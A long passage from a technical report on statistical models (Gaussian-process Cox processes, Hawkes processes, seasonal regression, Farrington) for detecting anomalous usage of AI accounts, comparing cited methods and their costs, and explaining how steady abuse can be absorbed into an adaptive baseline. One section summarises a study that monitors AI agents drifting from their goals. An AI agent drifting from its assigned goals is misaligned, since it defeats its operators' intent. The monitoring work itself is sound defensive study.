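variance = k(t\*, t\*) − **k**\*ᵀ (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹ **k**\*.

The matrix W⁻¹ acts as measurement noise. The count from an hour with an expected count of 40 measures the log rate with a standard deviation of 1/√40, or about 0.16, while the count from a night-time hour with an expected count of 4 measures it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model therefore needs many nights of data to estimate the night-time log rate as precisely as it can estimate the afternoon log rate from a few afternoons.

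Most of the computing time goes into solving linear systems with n × n matrices, which takes a number of operations proportional to n³. Ninety days of hourly bins give n = 2,160, or about 10 billion operations per Newton step. Five-minute bins would make n 12 times as large, so each step would take 1,728 times as many operations, and the matrix alone would fill 5.4 gigabytes.

### Sampling, INLA and variational methods

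Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws thousands of curves from the posterior instead of approximating it by a Gaussian. Given enough time, it converges to the exact posterior for the binned model. *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (Rooijakkers and Fong, 2026) compared MCMC with a variational method on simulated series of about 46 events. MCMC took 92.3 seconds per series and had a squared error of 0.10, while the variational method took 0.95 seconds and had a squared error of 0.12.

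On new events, however, MCMC had a much lower log-likelihood than the approximation (−34.3 compared with −22.5). This is odd, because a method that targets the exact posterior should not do so much worse than an approximation of the same model. The sampler's settings or how the test calculated the score may be partly responsible. The running times are easier to interpret. Even at a minute and a half per account, 100,000 accounts would take more than 100 days of computing.

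Integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA) extends the Laplace method. It uses covariance structures whose inverse matrices are mostly zeros, so the matrix calculations require much less computation. It also repeats the approximation for several values of the hyperparameters and averages the results, weighting each by the posterior probability of the values used. The plain Laplace algorithm uses only the best value, which leaves out uncertainty about the hyperparameters.

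Yang, Rue and Zeitler (2026), in *ISBO*, used INLA to estimate the rate of firearm crime in Washington, D.C., from 342 incidents over 60 days. The fit took 2.27 seconds, compared with 35.74 for an earlier Laplace-based method. Both estimates peaked around day 30 and again near day 50. The earlier method gave a much narrower uncertainty band and put the rate near zero at the start, even though incidents occurred then. In a separate test on taxi locations, INLA's running time stayed almost constant up to 55,000 events. Running time depends mainly on the number of points that represent the curve, so an account with 400 requests an hour would take about as long to fit as one with 40.

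Variational methods approximate the posterior with a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, fitted to be as close to it as possible. Many also represent the curve by its values at a small set of "inducing" points. Using too few points blurs sharp changes. On a record of earthquakes in time and space, Rooijakkers and Fong had enough memory for only ten points per dimension, and the estimated total number of events drifted from the number observed. A usage baseline has only the time dimension, so it can use many more points, though a long log with a daily cycle needs several per day.

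### Fitting a long log one bin at a time

State-space methods process the bins in time order. For many covariance functions, a short list of numbers called the state summarizes everything about the past that is needed to predict the future. For each bin, a Kalman filter predicts the state, compares the prediction with the observation, and corrects the state. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of bins rather than its cube.

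Poisson counts need one extra approximation. For each new bin, the filter used by Solin and colleagues combines its Gaussian prediction of f with the Poisson likelihood of the count, then replaces the result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. On 1,000 simulated counts, the filter took 0.13 seconds, compared with 6.17 seconds for a method that used the full matrix. Its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2,693.5, compared with 2,645.5 for the full-matrix method, a difference of about 0.05 per bin.

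The aircraft model has a state of 59 numbers, three for the trend and 28 for each of the two cycles. An ordinary Kalman filter needs operations in proportion to 59³, about 205,000, for every daily bin, and the record from 1919 has 35,959 bins. Solin and colleagues reduced this to 59², about 3,500, with an "infinite-horizon" filter. Far from the start of a regular series, the uncertainty about the state settles at a value that depends mainly on how noisy the latest observation is, so the filter computes these values in advance for a range of noise levels and looks them up. With it they reproduced the earlier time-of-year pattern and also found a day-of-week effect. The filter is least accurate near the ends of a record, as their fit to British coal-mining disasters showed for the 1850s.

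A usage model with a trend and two cycles would be about the same size. Updating 100,000 accounts every hour would take hundreds of millions of multiplications for each matrix operation, a small load for one server. The update also suits detection because the filter makes a prediction for each hour before it receives that hour's count.

The hyperparameters can also change online. Solin and colleagues followed one household's electricity use, measured every minute for 1,442 days. They adjusted the hyperparameters slightly every hour using a rolling ten-day window, and each adjustment took about 0.26 seconds. The model learned to weaken the daily cycle when the house stood empty for days. However, this experiment used continuous measurements rather than counts. For the aircraft LGCP, they learned the hyperparameters from the whole record, so the paper does not demonstrate online learning of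 an LGCP's hyperparameters.

Later papers used the aircraft record to test faster filters. *State Space Expectation Propagation* (2020) used it with the same three kinds of covariance term. *Fast Variational Learning in State-Space Gaussian Process Models* (2020) fitted it with a variational filter. That paper's results suggest that test predictions can improve more slowly when an analyst tunes the hyperparameters on the variational objective rather than the marginal likelihood.

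### Two new approaches from 2026

All the methods above fit each account separately, even if accounts share hyperparameters. *Amortized Variational Inference of Latent Intensities from Replicated Point Patterns* (Liu, Miscouridou and Sulem, 2026) instead trains one neural network on thousands of small datasets. The network takes the event times from several days that share a rate and returns a distribution over rate curves. Researchers call this amortized inference because the computation used for training is spread over all later uses.

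On simulated data with four days per dataset, the network took 7.53 milliseconds, while an LGCP fitted by a variational method took 6.31 seconds. The network's typical error was 1.55, compared with 1.86 for the LGCP. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate 93.3% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the LGCP's. With 64 days per dataset, the network's error fell to 0.82. The accuracy comparison somewhat favoured the network, because it had trained on 4,500 datasets from the same simulator, and the simulator did not use the exponential link that defines an LGCP.

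Liu and colleagues also tested the network on bicycle hires in Chicago, at stations not used in training. It predicted a held-out day slightly better than the LGCP, with a mean log-likelihood of 111.0 compared with 108.8, and took 27 milliseconds instead of 24.4 seconds. For 100,000 accounts, that would mean 45 minutes instead of 28 days. The speed advantage would be smaller over a well-chosen LGCP method such as the state-space filter, which at 0.13 seconds each would process 100,000 logs of 1,000 bins in under four hours, although the two studies used different hardware and data.

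The assumption that the days in a dataset share one rate is a larger obstacle for usage data. Liu and colleagues matched days by station, month and weekday, then removed groups whose counts differed too much. An operator can't discard days this way, because the baseline has to predict the variation between them.

Rooijakkers and Fong replace the Gaussian process with a rule that predicts when the next event in the same period would fall, given the events so far. Their method, called a martingale posterior, simulates 2,000 further events, updating the rule after each one, and repeats the simulation many times. The spread of the resulting rate curves measures the uncertainty. The method doesn't require choosing a covariance function, and it took 0.49 seconds on the simulated series of 46 events, about half as long as the variational LGCP. Its squared error was slightly higher (0.13 versus 0.12),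 and its log-likelihood on new events was better by less than the combined standard error.

The method models the timing of events separately from their total number. With its default prior, a single observed period with 40 requests gives a posterior for the expected total with mean 40 and variance 40. The prediction for another period then has a variance of 80 and a standard deviation of 8.9. This variance includes the uncertainty from observing only one period, but it assumes that the next period has the same underlying rate. The method may therefore be more useful for learning how an account's activity varies over the day than for predicting the next day's total. The computation required also grows with the square of the number of events, which is a drawback for busy accounts.

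### From the log rate to a predicted count

Whichever method the analyst uses, the predicted log rate for a future hour is roughly Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The standard deviation includes both error in the estimated curve, which shrinks with more history, and real variation from hour to hour, which does not.

The expected count for the hour, Λ, is then log-normal. Its mean is μ = exp(m + σ²/2), and its variance is μ²(exp(σ²) − 1). Given Λ, the count N is Poisson, with both mean and variance equal to Λ. The variance of the count is the average of the Poisson variance plus the variance of Λ itself:

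Var(N) = E[Λ] + Var(Λ) = μ + μ²(exp(σ²) − 1).

With μ = 40 and σ = 0.3, the variance is 40 + 1,600 × 0.094 = 191, so the standard deviation is 13.8 rather than the 6.3 of a plain Poisson process. The probability of 65 or more requests in an hour is about 0.05, compared with 0.0002 under the Poisson model. An alert set at 65 requests would therefore raise a false alarm about every 20 hours, rather than once in 5,800 hours.

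The second term grows with the square of the mean, so uncertainty about the rate increases the standard deviation most for busy accounts. With σ = 0.3, the standard deviation rises only from 2 to 2.3 at 4 requests an hour, but from 20 to 124 at 400 an hour. Reducing σ is worth some effort. If a better weekly cycle or a list of customer launches cut σ to 0.15, the standard deviation for the 40-request account would fall to 8.7.

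The formula also shows which kinds of overdispersion the model can represent. The account that switches between rates of 20 and 60 had a count variance of 440, and an LGCP with σ = 0.47 has the same variance. The account whose prompts each trigger eight model calls is harder to match because its variance is always eight times its mean, which gives 320 at 40 calls an hour and 32 at 4. An LGCP with σ = 0.40 matches the variance of 320 but gives only 6.8 at 4 calls an hour. It would therefore raise too many false alarms at night, which is another reason to count prompts and the calls per prompt separately.

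### Absorbed anomalies and distant forecasts

A flexible model can fit an attack as part of the normal rate. In the one-bin example, the estimated rate rose from 40 to 60.4 after an hour with 65 requests. The count is only 0.6 standard deviations above that new estimate, so an operator who scored each hour against a curve fitted to data that included that hour would miss the attack. If a long length-scale instead lets data from the surrounding weeks determine the log rate to within 0.05, the same hour raises the estimate only to 42, and the count is 3.5 standard deviations above it.

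Scoring each hour against a forecast made beforehand prevents this for the first hour of an attack, but not for later ones. With the prior from the one-bin example and a length-scale of six hours, the correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.97. After one hour at 65, the forecast for the next is about 60, so a thief who keeps the account at 65 looks almost normal from the second hour on. A length-scale of 20 minutes would bring the forecast back to about 41, but the model would then treat most of the variation as unpredictable, and every forecast would be wide.

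Old attacks in the training data also distort the hyperparameters. They raise the estimated variance of the short-term term, which widens the forecasts for every account that shares that variance. Yang and colleagues constrain their model with priors that set the probability of a large standard deviation, P(standard deviation > u) = α. An operator could use u = 0.5 and α = 0.01 for the short-term term and put a similar prior on its length-scale. These priors have the most effect when an account has little data.

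Forecasts far from the data fail differently, by returning to the prior. Suppose the account's traffic has recently doubled to 80 requests an hour, the prior mean is still 40, and the trend has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale and a length-scale of two weeks. If the model is given only the current level, its median forecast falls to 56 after two weeks and 44 after four, although nothing suggests that the customer will leave. The uncertainty also returns to its prior level. After four weeks, the 95% range for the rate runs from 17 to 116, so a count of 80 would raise no alarm, and a thief who added 30 requests an hour would go undetected.

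A gap in the logs has the same effect, because the state-space filter also returns to the prior covariance when observations are missing. Updating the model every hour keeps most forecasts close to the data. The account's constant term b_a helps with longer gaps because it does not fade, so the forecast returns to the account's long-run average instead of the group's.

### Cross-validation of the fitted rate

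Cross-validation can reveal both kinds of error before an operator relies on the model. The analyst hides part of the log, fits the model to the rest and checks how well it predicts the hidden part. Montcho and colleagues argue that the natural unit to hide is a region together with everything observed in it, including the absence of events. For a usage log, the region would be a block of time, such as a day. If the analyst removed single requests but kept the surrounding time, the model would be fitted as if no requests had arrived at those moments.

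The usual score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the hidden data. If a hidden hour contains 40 requests, a Poisson model with a rate of 40 scores −2.8 and the LGCP with σ = 0.3 scores −3.5. If it contains 65, the Poisson model scores −9.6 and the LGCP −5.2. The wider prediction scores slightly lower in ordinary hours and much higher in busy ones, so the total over many hours shows whether the extra width matches the account's behavior. The score is proper, which means that a model can't improve its expected score by giving probabilities other than the true ones.

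A popular alternative is thinning, which assigns each event at random to a training set or a test set. Montcho and colleagues object that thinning rarely corresponds to a prediction anyone needs to make, and that it works best with large numbers of events. In anomaly detection, it can also favor the wrong model. If a thief used the account on Tuesday afternoon, about half of the extra requests would land in each set. A model flexible enough to learn the spike from the training set would then predict the test set well, and the analyst would choose it even though it treats attacks as normal activity. Holding out all of Tuesday prevents this because the training set then contains none of the spike.

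Refitting the model for every hidden day would be slow. Montcho and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the hidden block's contribution from a model already fitted to all the data. They keep the same trial values of the hyperparameters and change only their weights. This assumes that no single block has much influence on the hyperparameters. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary day but doubtful for one with a large incident, so an analyst should fully refit the model for such days.

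The held-out block should match how the operator will use the model. Hiding a day with data on both sides tests how well the model fills a gap, which is easier than forecasting. For a detector that looks one hour ahead, the analyst should fit the model only to data from before each test hour. For new customers, the analyst should hide whole accounts, much as Liu and colleagues tested their network on unseen bicycle stations. Statisticians still lack an agreed theory of cross-validation for data correlated over time, so a small difference in score is weak grounds for choosing one covariance function over another.

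## Other models of the normal rate and when to prefer them

An operator can often predict an account's counts without a log Gaussian Cox process (LGCP). Some alternatives are much faster to compute, and others describe behavior that an LGCP doesn't, such as one agent action that triggers a chain of calls. Public health agencies have used the faster methods on disease reports for decades, so the best comparisons of these methods use simulated outbreaks rather than AI usage.

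### Rolling averages

The simplest baseline compares the current count y with the mean m and standard deviation s of the last few comparable counts:

z = (y − m) / s.

The method assumes that the rate was constant over those periods and that counts are roughly Gaussian. It needs only a few days of data and almost no computation, so it suits new accounts with steady usage. If the account has a daily cycle, the operator can compare 15:00 today with 15:00 on the last seven working days.

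*Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2017) examines a version from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which uses the previous seven days and raises an alarm when z exceeds 3. If the true mean and standard deviation were known, a Gaussian count would cause a false alarm about once in 740 tests. Because the method estimates both from seven counts, the actual rate is once in 65. False alarms are even more frequent when counts are small. If the seven days contain two 1s and five 2s, the false-alarm rate is 9.5% per test, so the method is a poor choice for refusals and other rare events.

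Past anomalies also distort the average. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) applied the method to salmonella reports in Germany. An outbreak in 2011 raised the limit so much that the method would have missed a smaller outbreak soon afterwards.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent counts more weight. After each count, the operator updates the average with

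m_new = a·y + (1 − a)·m_old

where a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.25, a count loses a quarter of its weight at each step. An EWMA alone has no daily cycle, but an analyst can combine it with a model that does. Sparks, Keighley and Muscatello (2009), in *Improving EWMA plans for detecting unusual increases in Poisson counts*, used a Poisson regression to forecast each day's disease count and an EWMA to detect unusual increases.

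### AMDM, a rolling method for agents

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) uses rolling averages to monitor AI agents. Its method, Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM), converts about 15 metrics, such as latency, cost and user feedback, into rolling z-scores. It combines these into five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and economic impact, and raises an alert if any score is too far from its exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA).

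AMDM also checks whether the five scores are unusual in combination. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (**s** − **m**)ᵀ C⁻¹ (**s** − **m**)

where **s** is the list of current scores, **m** their estimated means and C their covariance matrix. D² is large when scores that normally rise together move apart, even if each one is within its usual range. If the scores are Gaussian, D² exceeds 15.1 in 1% of normal steps.

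In simulations where agents drifted from their goals, AMDM took 5.6 seconds on average to raise an alert and had a false-positive rate of 0.9%, compared with 12.3 seconds and 4.5% for fixed thresholds. These results come from a single researcher, who ran each simulation ten times. Shukla also collected 8,400 events from a real office assistant, in which two people labelled the anomalies, but reports no separate results for them.

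Some of the figures also conflict. The results imply a gain over fixed thresholds of 6.7 seconds for goal drift and 7.5 seconds for safety violations, yet Shukla reports a range of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all types of anomaly. The false-positive rate also depends heavily on the threshold, and is 7.5% at a setting that catches 95% of anomalies.

AMDM updates the EWMA with the current score before comparing the two, so with its default weight of 0.25, every sudden jump looks a quarter smaller than it is. If a score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at every step, the EWMA rises with it and the gap between them never exceeds 0.3 standard deviations. D² also treats an unusual fall in activity like an unusual rise. Allévius and Höhle make the same objection to a closely related statistic and add that the statistic does not accumulate evidence over time, so it misses small or moderate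 changes.

### Seasonal regression and the Farrington method

A seasonal regression estimates the daily or yearly cycle from all the available history. For hourly usage, the expected count μ_t can follow

log μ_t = β₀ + β₁t + Σ [a_j sin(2πjt/P) + b_j cos(2πjt/P)]

where β₁ is a trend and P is the length of the cycle. An analyst would use one set of waves with P = 24 hours and another with P = 168. Negative binomial regression allows more variance than Poisson regression by adding a parameter κ, which makes the variance μ + μ²/κ.

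This is the same variance as an LGCP's if 1/κ = exp(σ²) − 1. For the 40-request account, κ = 10.6 gives a variance of 191, as the LGCP did with σ = 0.3. Unlike the LGCP, the regression treats hours as independent after allowing for the cycle. If a thief keeps the account at 65 requests an hour, the third hour is therefore as unusual under the regression as the first, whereas an LGCP with a six-hour length-scale soon adapts to the higher rate. But the regression also doesn't adapt to an ordinary busy afternoon, so it may raise several false alarms in a row.

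Fitting 20 coefficients to 90 days of hourly counts takes about 860,000 multiplications per step, compared with 10 billion operations for an LGCP that uses the full matrix.

Public health agencies often use a version called the Farrington method. According to Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, the agency for England and Wales relied on it for more than twenty years. Salmon and colleagues describe an improved form, which works as follows:

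1. Take several years of weekly counts and leave out the latest 26 weeks, so that an outbreak already under way doesn't raise the expected count.
2. Fit a regression with a trend, a level for each of ten periods of the year and a variance of φμ.
3. Give less weight to weeks far above the fitted curve, which may be past outbreaks, and fit the regression again.
4. Predict the current week's mean, and raise an alarm if the count exceeds a high quantile of a negative binomial distribution with that mean and a variance of φμ.

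The original method used only the weeks around the same date in earlier years. For usage data, the equivalent baseline for 15:00 on a Tuesday would be the 36 hourly counts for 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00 on the previous 12 Tuesdays. Reducing the weight of past outbreaks helps when the log contains undetected abuse, but the method can reduce it too much. This step also shrinks the estimated variance, so the improved method applies it only to more extreme weeks.

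*Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) compares 21 methods on 210,000 simulated weekly series with outbreaks. Negative binomial regression raised false alarms in 0.7% of normal weeks and detected 44.8% of outbreaks. The improved Farrington method had almost the same results (1.0% and 43.3%). Poisson regression detected 67.8% of outbreaks, but its false-alarm rate was 3.3% even though its threshold should have allowed at most 1%. The seven-day rolling method detected about as many outbreaks (66.3%) but had more than twice the false-alarm rate (6.9%).

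The test favored the plain regressions because Bédubourg and Le Strat generated the normal counts from the same kind of seasonal negative binomial model. Real usage has product launches and changing cycles, so it won't fit such a model as well. The simulated series also had no day-of-week effects.

Salmon and colleagues describe a Bayesian regression, close to an LGCP, that has a slowly changing level and is fitted with INLA. It is much slower than the Farrington method, and they recommend it for a few important series with known outside influences. An operator could likewise reserve the slower models for its largest customers.

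### Separating normal activity from unusual events

The Farrington method reduces the weight of past outbreaks after fitting a first curve. Ihler, Hutchins and Smyth (2006), in *Adaptive event detection with time-varying poisson processes*, instead estimate normal activity and unusual events together. Their Markov-modulated Poisson model divides each count into two parts:

y_t = normal_t + extra_t.

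The model treats each count as the sum of a normal part and an extra part caused by events. The normal part is Poisson, with a mean that depends on the day of the week and the time of day. A hidden state determines whether an event is in progress. During an event, the extra part is Poisson with its own mean, and otherwise it is zero. The state follows a Markov chain, meaning that its next value depends only on its current one, so an event can last for several periods.

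Suppose the account normally averages 40 requests an hour and would average 60 during an event. An event has a 1% chance of starting in any hour and a 90% chance of continuing into the next. If the account sends 55 requests in an hour, which is below the threshold of 65, that count is (60/40)⁵⁵e⁻²⁰, or about ten times, more likely during an event than in a normal hour. This raises the probability of an event from 1% to 9%. After a second hour with 55 requests the probability is 50%, and after a third it is 89%.

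*Statistical Models for Event Detection in Count Data*, the project's page at the University of California, Irvine, describes tests of such models on traffic counts from an optical sensor at the doors of a campus building and from sensors under the I-405 freeway. The researchers checked the results against a list of known events that they had kept out of the fitting. The list was only partial, so an alarm without a matching entry may still have been a real event. According to the page, modeling persistence lets the method find slight but sustained changes and estimate how long they lasted.

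Building and road traffic have daily cycles like those in usage logs, but a person usually passes through a door once, while an agent may make dozens of calls in one run. The model assumes that normal counts are Poisson, so it would mistake many agent runs for events on an account whose counts have a variance eight times their mean. It suits prompt counts better than call counts. Fitting it with MCMC takes more computation than fitting a regression, but once the analyst has fixed the parameters, each hourly update takes only a few multiplications. It is most useful when an operator suspects that the log contains past abuse but has no labels.

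### Hawkes processes

In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. A common version is

λ(t) = ν(t) + Σ α exp(−δ(t − tᵢ))

where the sum covers all events before t. The background rate is ν(t), each event adds α to the rate, and δ sets how quickly that addition fades. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) notes that the background can vary with time, so it can include a daily cycle.

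*A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes the process equivalently as a set of clusters. Background events arrive as a Poisson process, and each one starts a cluster in which events can trigger further events. The branching ratio, α/δ, is the average number of events that one event triggers directly. It must be below 1, or activity would grow without limit. A cluster then contains 1/(1 − α/δ) events on average, including the background event.

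In a Hawkes process, each event can trigger more events, much as an agent calls a tool, reads the result and calls another. But the model's cluster sizes may not match the agent's. A Hawkes process that averages eight events per cluster has a branching ratio of 0.875. Because its cluster sizes vary widely, the variance of its event count over long windows is 64 times the mean. If every prompt triggers exactly eight calls, the variance is only eight times the mean. An analyst should compare the predicted cluster sizes with the log before using the model.

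With the exponential form above, a program can update a running total of the excitation at each event, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of events. Estimating α and δ separately is harder. *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026), a study of pain events in sickle cell disease, found that different pairs of values with the same branching ratio can fit almost equally well. The analyst then knows roughly how many calls one call triggers, but not how soon they will come.

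### One burst under two models

Suppose the 40-request account has been quiet for several minutes and then sends ten requests two seconds apart. The LGCP fits this burst as a rise in the background rate. With one-minute bins, a median rate of 40 an hour, a standard deviation of 1 for the log rate and a length-scale of one hour, applying the Laplace method to the minute with the burst raises the estimated rate to about 454 an hour. Before any more data arrive, the forecast for half an hour later is still 269 an hour.

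A Hawkes process with a background rate of 8 an hour, α = 0.16 per second and δ = 0.2 per second has a branching ratio of 0.8, so its long-run average is also 40 an hour. Just before the second request, the rate is 394 an hour, with 8 from the background and 386 from the first request. The probability that the second request is a background event is therefore 8/394, or 2%. Adding these probabilities over the burst gives an expected 1.1 background events and 8.9 triggered ones.

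Immediately after the tenth request, the rate is about 1,720 an hour, far higher than under the LGCP. But the expected rate falls to 193 after one minute and 54 after two, and it is back at 40 half an hour later. A few quiet minutes would also lower the LGCP's forecast.

The choice of model affects which attacks an operator can detect. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop and makes a call every two seconds. A Poisson baseline of 40 calls an hour predicts 0.67 a minute, and the account makes 30, so the anomaly is obvious within a minute. Under the Hawkes process, each call adds 0.8 to the expected number of later calls, and the rate integrated over a minute is about 24. The 30 calls are only 1.2 standard deviations above that. After ten minutes the difference is 3.8 standard deviations, but by then the agent has made 300 calls. An operator who uses a Hawkes baseline should therefore also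 limit the number of calls per prompt.

### Why counts may not reveal the cause

An analyst cannot always distinguish a changing background from self-excitation using only the means and correlations of event counts. *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (2026) constructs a Cox process in which no event triggers another, and a Hawkes process with exactly the same mean and spectrum. Counts from the two processes therefore have the same variances and correlations for any window. The Hawkes process has a branching strength of about 0.40, so an analyst who fitted it to the Cox data using only means and correlations would find substantial excitation where none exists.

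The skewness of the counts can distinguish this Cox process from the Hawkes process. The Cox process switches between two equally common rates, like the earlier account that alternated between 20 and 60 requests an hour. Its rate is symmetric around the mean, so a measure called the third factorial cumulant is zero, whereas it is positive for the Hawkes process. In simulations, a test based on this measure identified the Hawkes process in 5.7% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting, with false positives in about 3% to 5%. The test doesn't help with an LGCP, whose log-normal rate is also skewed.

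Exact event times contain more information than hourly totals because they preserve the order of events within the hour. Identifiers that link calls to prompts, like those in Cowork's logs, are even better because the analyst doesn't have to infer which calls a prompt triggered. Hawkes processes are more useful when these identifiers are missing, for example when a customer's own software runs the agent and the provider receives only separate requests.

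Both causes can operate at once. *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data* (2026) mentions earlier work that used an LGCP as the background of a Hawkes process. Santitissadeekorn, Short and Lloyd (2025), in *Influence network reconstruction from discrete time-series of count data*, fitted a similar model to binned counts. The rate in bin k is exp(x_k) + g_k, where x_k is a random Gaussian curve and g_k rises after each event and then fades. On 4,000 simulated bins, the error in the estimated parameters fell quickly and then levelled off. This is encouraging, but the data came from the same model they fitted. A model of real logs would also need a daily cycle, which adds a third possible cause of a busy hour.

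### Neural point processes

A neural point process replaces the fixed excitation formula with a neural network. After each event, the network updates a list of numbers **h** that summarizes the history. In one simple version, the rate until the next event is

λ(t) = exp(**v**·**h** + w(t − tᵢ) + c)

where tᵢ is the time of the last event and **v**, w and c are learned parameters. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the observed event times, using the same point-process likelihood as an LGCP.

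A neural point process can learn patterns that a standard Hawkes process can't represent. Suppose an agent always waits one second after the first failed call, two after the second, and four after the third. The exponential Hawkes rate is highest immediately after each failure, when this agent never calls. A neural point process can learn the growing delay, and it can use the type of each event as well as its time.

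A neural process needs much more data and computation. An operator would have to train one network on the pooled logs of many accounts, and the network could learn past abuse in those logs as normal behavior for every account. A single trained network also gives one rate with no measure of its uncertainty. Training several networks and comparing their predictions gives a rough measure, but takes several times as much computation. A neural process therefore makes most sense for a large platform with millions of events whose order and timing matter.

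### Choosing a model

The table compares the options for one account. The amounts of history are rules of thumb rather than published requirements.

| Model | History needed | Seasonality | Self-excitation | Uncertainty about the rate | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling mean or EWMA | About a week | Only by comparing similar hours | No | Partial, with a corrected limit | Negligible |
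| Seasonal negative binomial regression | Six to twelve weeks | Fixed cycles and a trend | No, but allows extra variance | Partial, from errors in the coefficients | Low |
| Markov-modulated Poisson | Several weeks, possibly with old abuse | Fixed daily and weekly cycles | No, but events persist | Yes, with MCMC | Moderate to fit, low to update |
| LGCP | Several weeks, or less with pooling | Cycles can change | No | Yes | Low with a filter, high with MCMC |
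| Hawkes process | At least hundreds of exact event times | Through the background rate | Yes | Only with a Bayesian fit | Grows with the number of events |
| Neural point process | Pooled logs from many accounts | Learned from clock times | Yes, including delays | Little, unless trained repeatedly | High |

For most established accounts, a seasonal negative binomial regression on hourly prompt counts is a sensible first choice. It is enough if the cycle is stable, the operator can group calls by prompt, and there are enough comparable hours to estimate the rate well. For an account whose hourly counts have a mean of 40 and a variance of 320, an average over 36 comparable hours has a variance of 320/36, or about 9. This raises the standard deviation of the prediction only from 17.9 to 18.1. With only three comparable hours, the standard deviation would be 20.7, so fully accounting for uncertainty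 in the estimated rate matters more for new accounts.

The main reason to move to an LGCP is persistence, meaning that an unusually busy or quiet hour tends to be followed by another. The analyst can check for it by correlating each hour's prediction error with the next hour's. If the correlation is near zero, an LGCP will improve the forecasts little. If it is 0.5 and the regression forecasts 40 requests for each of two consecutive hours, seeing 65 in the first should raise the forecast for the second to about 52. The regression won't make this adjustment. An LGCP takes more computation, so the operator should first confirm that it also predicts held-out days better.

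## Turning a fitted rate into an anomaly score

A regression or a log Gaussian Cox process (LGCP) gives a rate for every moment and a predictive distribution for every future count. An anomaly score measures how poorly new activity fits that rate or distribution. The simplest scores use the count in one window. Others use the underlying rate, the spacing of requests, a single event or a run of slightly unusual hours. Each kind of score can miss activity that another would detect.

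### The tail probability of one count

The score for a high count y is the predictive probability of a count at least that high, P(N ≥ y). For a low count, it is P(N ≤ y). A lower probability means a more anomalous count, so software often reports −log₁₀ of the probability, which turns 0.001 into 3. An operator who wants to detect both high and low counts can double the smaller of the two probabilities.

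With an LGCP, a program can estimate the probability by drawing several thousand rates from the forecast, calculating the Poisson tail for each and averaging the results. For the 40-request account with a log-rate standard deviation of 0.3, the probability of a count of 80 or more is about 0.011. Under a Poisson model with a known rate of 40, the probability would be below one in a million.

The same calculation applies to unusually quiet hours, which can matter because a customer's agent may have crashed or an intruder may have turned off the logging. A count of 20 or fewer has a probability of 0.0004 under the Poisson model and 0.046 under the LGCP. At three in the morning, when the account averages 4 requests an hour, an hour with no requests has a probability of 0.018 even if the rate is known exactly, so one empty hour is weak evidence of a problem.

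The probability of the exact count would be a poor score because it depends on how busy the account is. The most likely count of a Poisson process with a mean of 40 has a probability of 0.063. With a mean of 4,000, it is 0.0063, so an ordinary hour on the busier account would look ten times as unusual.

Tail probabilities are coarse for rare events. If an account normally has 0.2 refusals an hour, the probability of one or more in an hour is 0.18 and the probability of two or more is 0.018, with no possible values in between. Most hours have no refusals, so an hourly score can't detect that refusals have stopped.

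### The probability that the rate is high

A small tail probability means that a count is surprising, but not that the rate has risen enough to matter. If an account normally sends 4,000 requests an hour and its log rate has a standard deviation of 0.05, an hour with 4,600 requests has a tail probability of about 0.003, although the increase is only 15%. The operator can instead calculate an exceedance probability, which is the probability, given the data so far, that the current rate is more than c times its expected value.

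The closest published precedent for using an LGCP this way comes from disease surveillance. Diggle, Rowlingson and Su (2004), in *Point Process Methodology for On-line Spatio-temporal Disease Surveillance*, analyzed calls about stomach and bowel symptoms to NHS Direct, a British telephone advice service. The journal version appeared in 2005. Their data contained all 7,126 such cases from the county of Hampshire in 2001 and 2002, or about ten a day, each with a date and a home location. They divided the rate at place x on day t into three factors:

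λ(x, t) = λ₀(x) μ₀(t) R(x, t).

The first factor, λ₀(x), is the usual pattern of cases across the county, estimated by smoothing the locations of past cases. The second, μ₀(t), is the expected number of cases per day, estimated by a Poisson regression with day-of-week effects, a yearly cycle and a trend. Sundays had about 60% more cases than midweek days, partly because other medical advice was harder to get. R(x, t), the log-Gaussian part of the model, is the unexplained variation and has a mean of 1. Its correlation fades over about 0.19 kilometres and two days, so the model suits small, brief clusters.

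Every night, a Markov chain Monte Carlo program used the latest five days of cases to draw samples of R at locations on a fine grid. The exceedance probability at each location was the share of samples in which R exceeded a threshold c. A website mapped these probabilities for c = 2, 4 and 8, highlighting only places where the probability was close to 1. The map for 6 March 2003 with c = 4 showed three possible anomalies near the edges of the county. Diggle and colleagues expected health officials to dismiss an anomaly that vanished the next day and to act on one that lasted several days or appeared at higher values of c.

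The paper demonstrates the procedure but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. c must also be chosen carefully, because the fitted model includes large values of R as part of normal variation. With the estimated variance of 8.85 for log R, R exceeds 4 at about 2.5% of places and times even when nothing unusual is happening. Diggle and colleagues suggested choosing c from the quantiles of R instead, which would make c 1.6 for the top 5% and 12.1 for the top 1%.

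An AI account has no location to map, so R(t) is the current rate divided by its usual level. When the account that usually sends 40 requests an hour sends 65, the Laplace approximation gives a rate of about 60, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on the log scale. The probability that the rate exceeds its usual level is 0.94 for a factor of 1.25, 0.52 for a factor of 1.5, and 0.01 for a factor of 2. The operator can choose the threshold c based on how large an increase is worth investigating.

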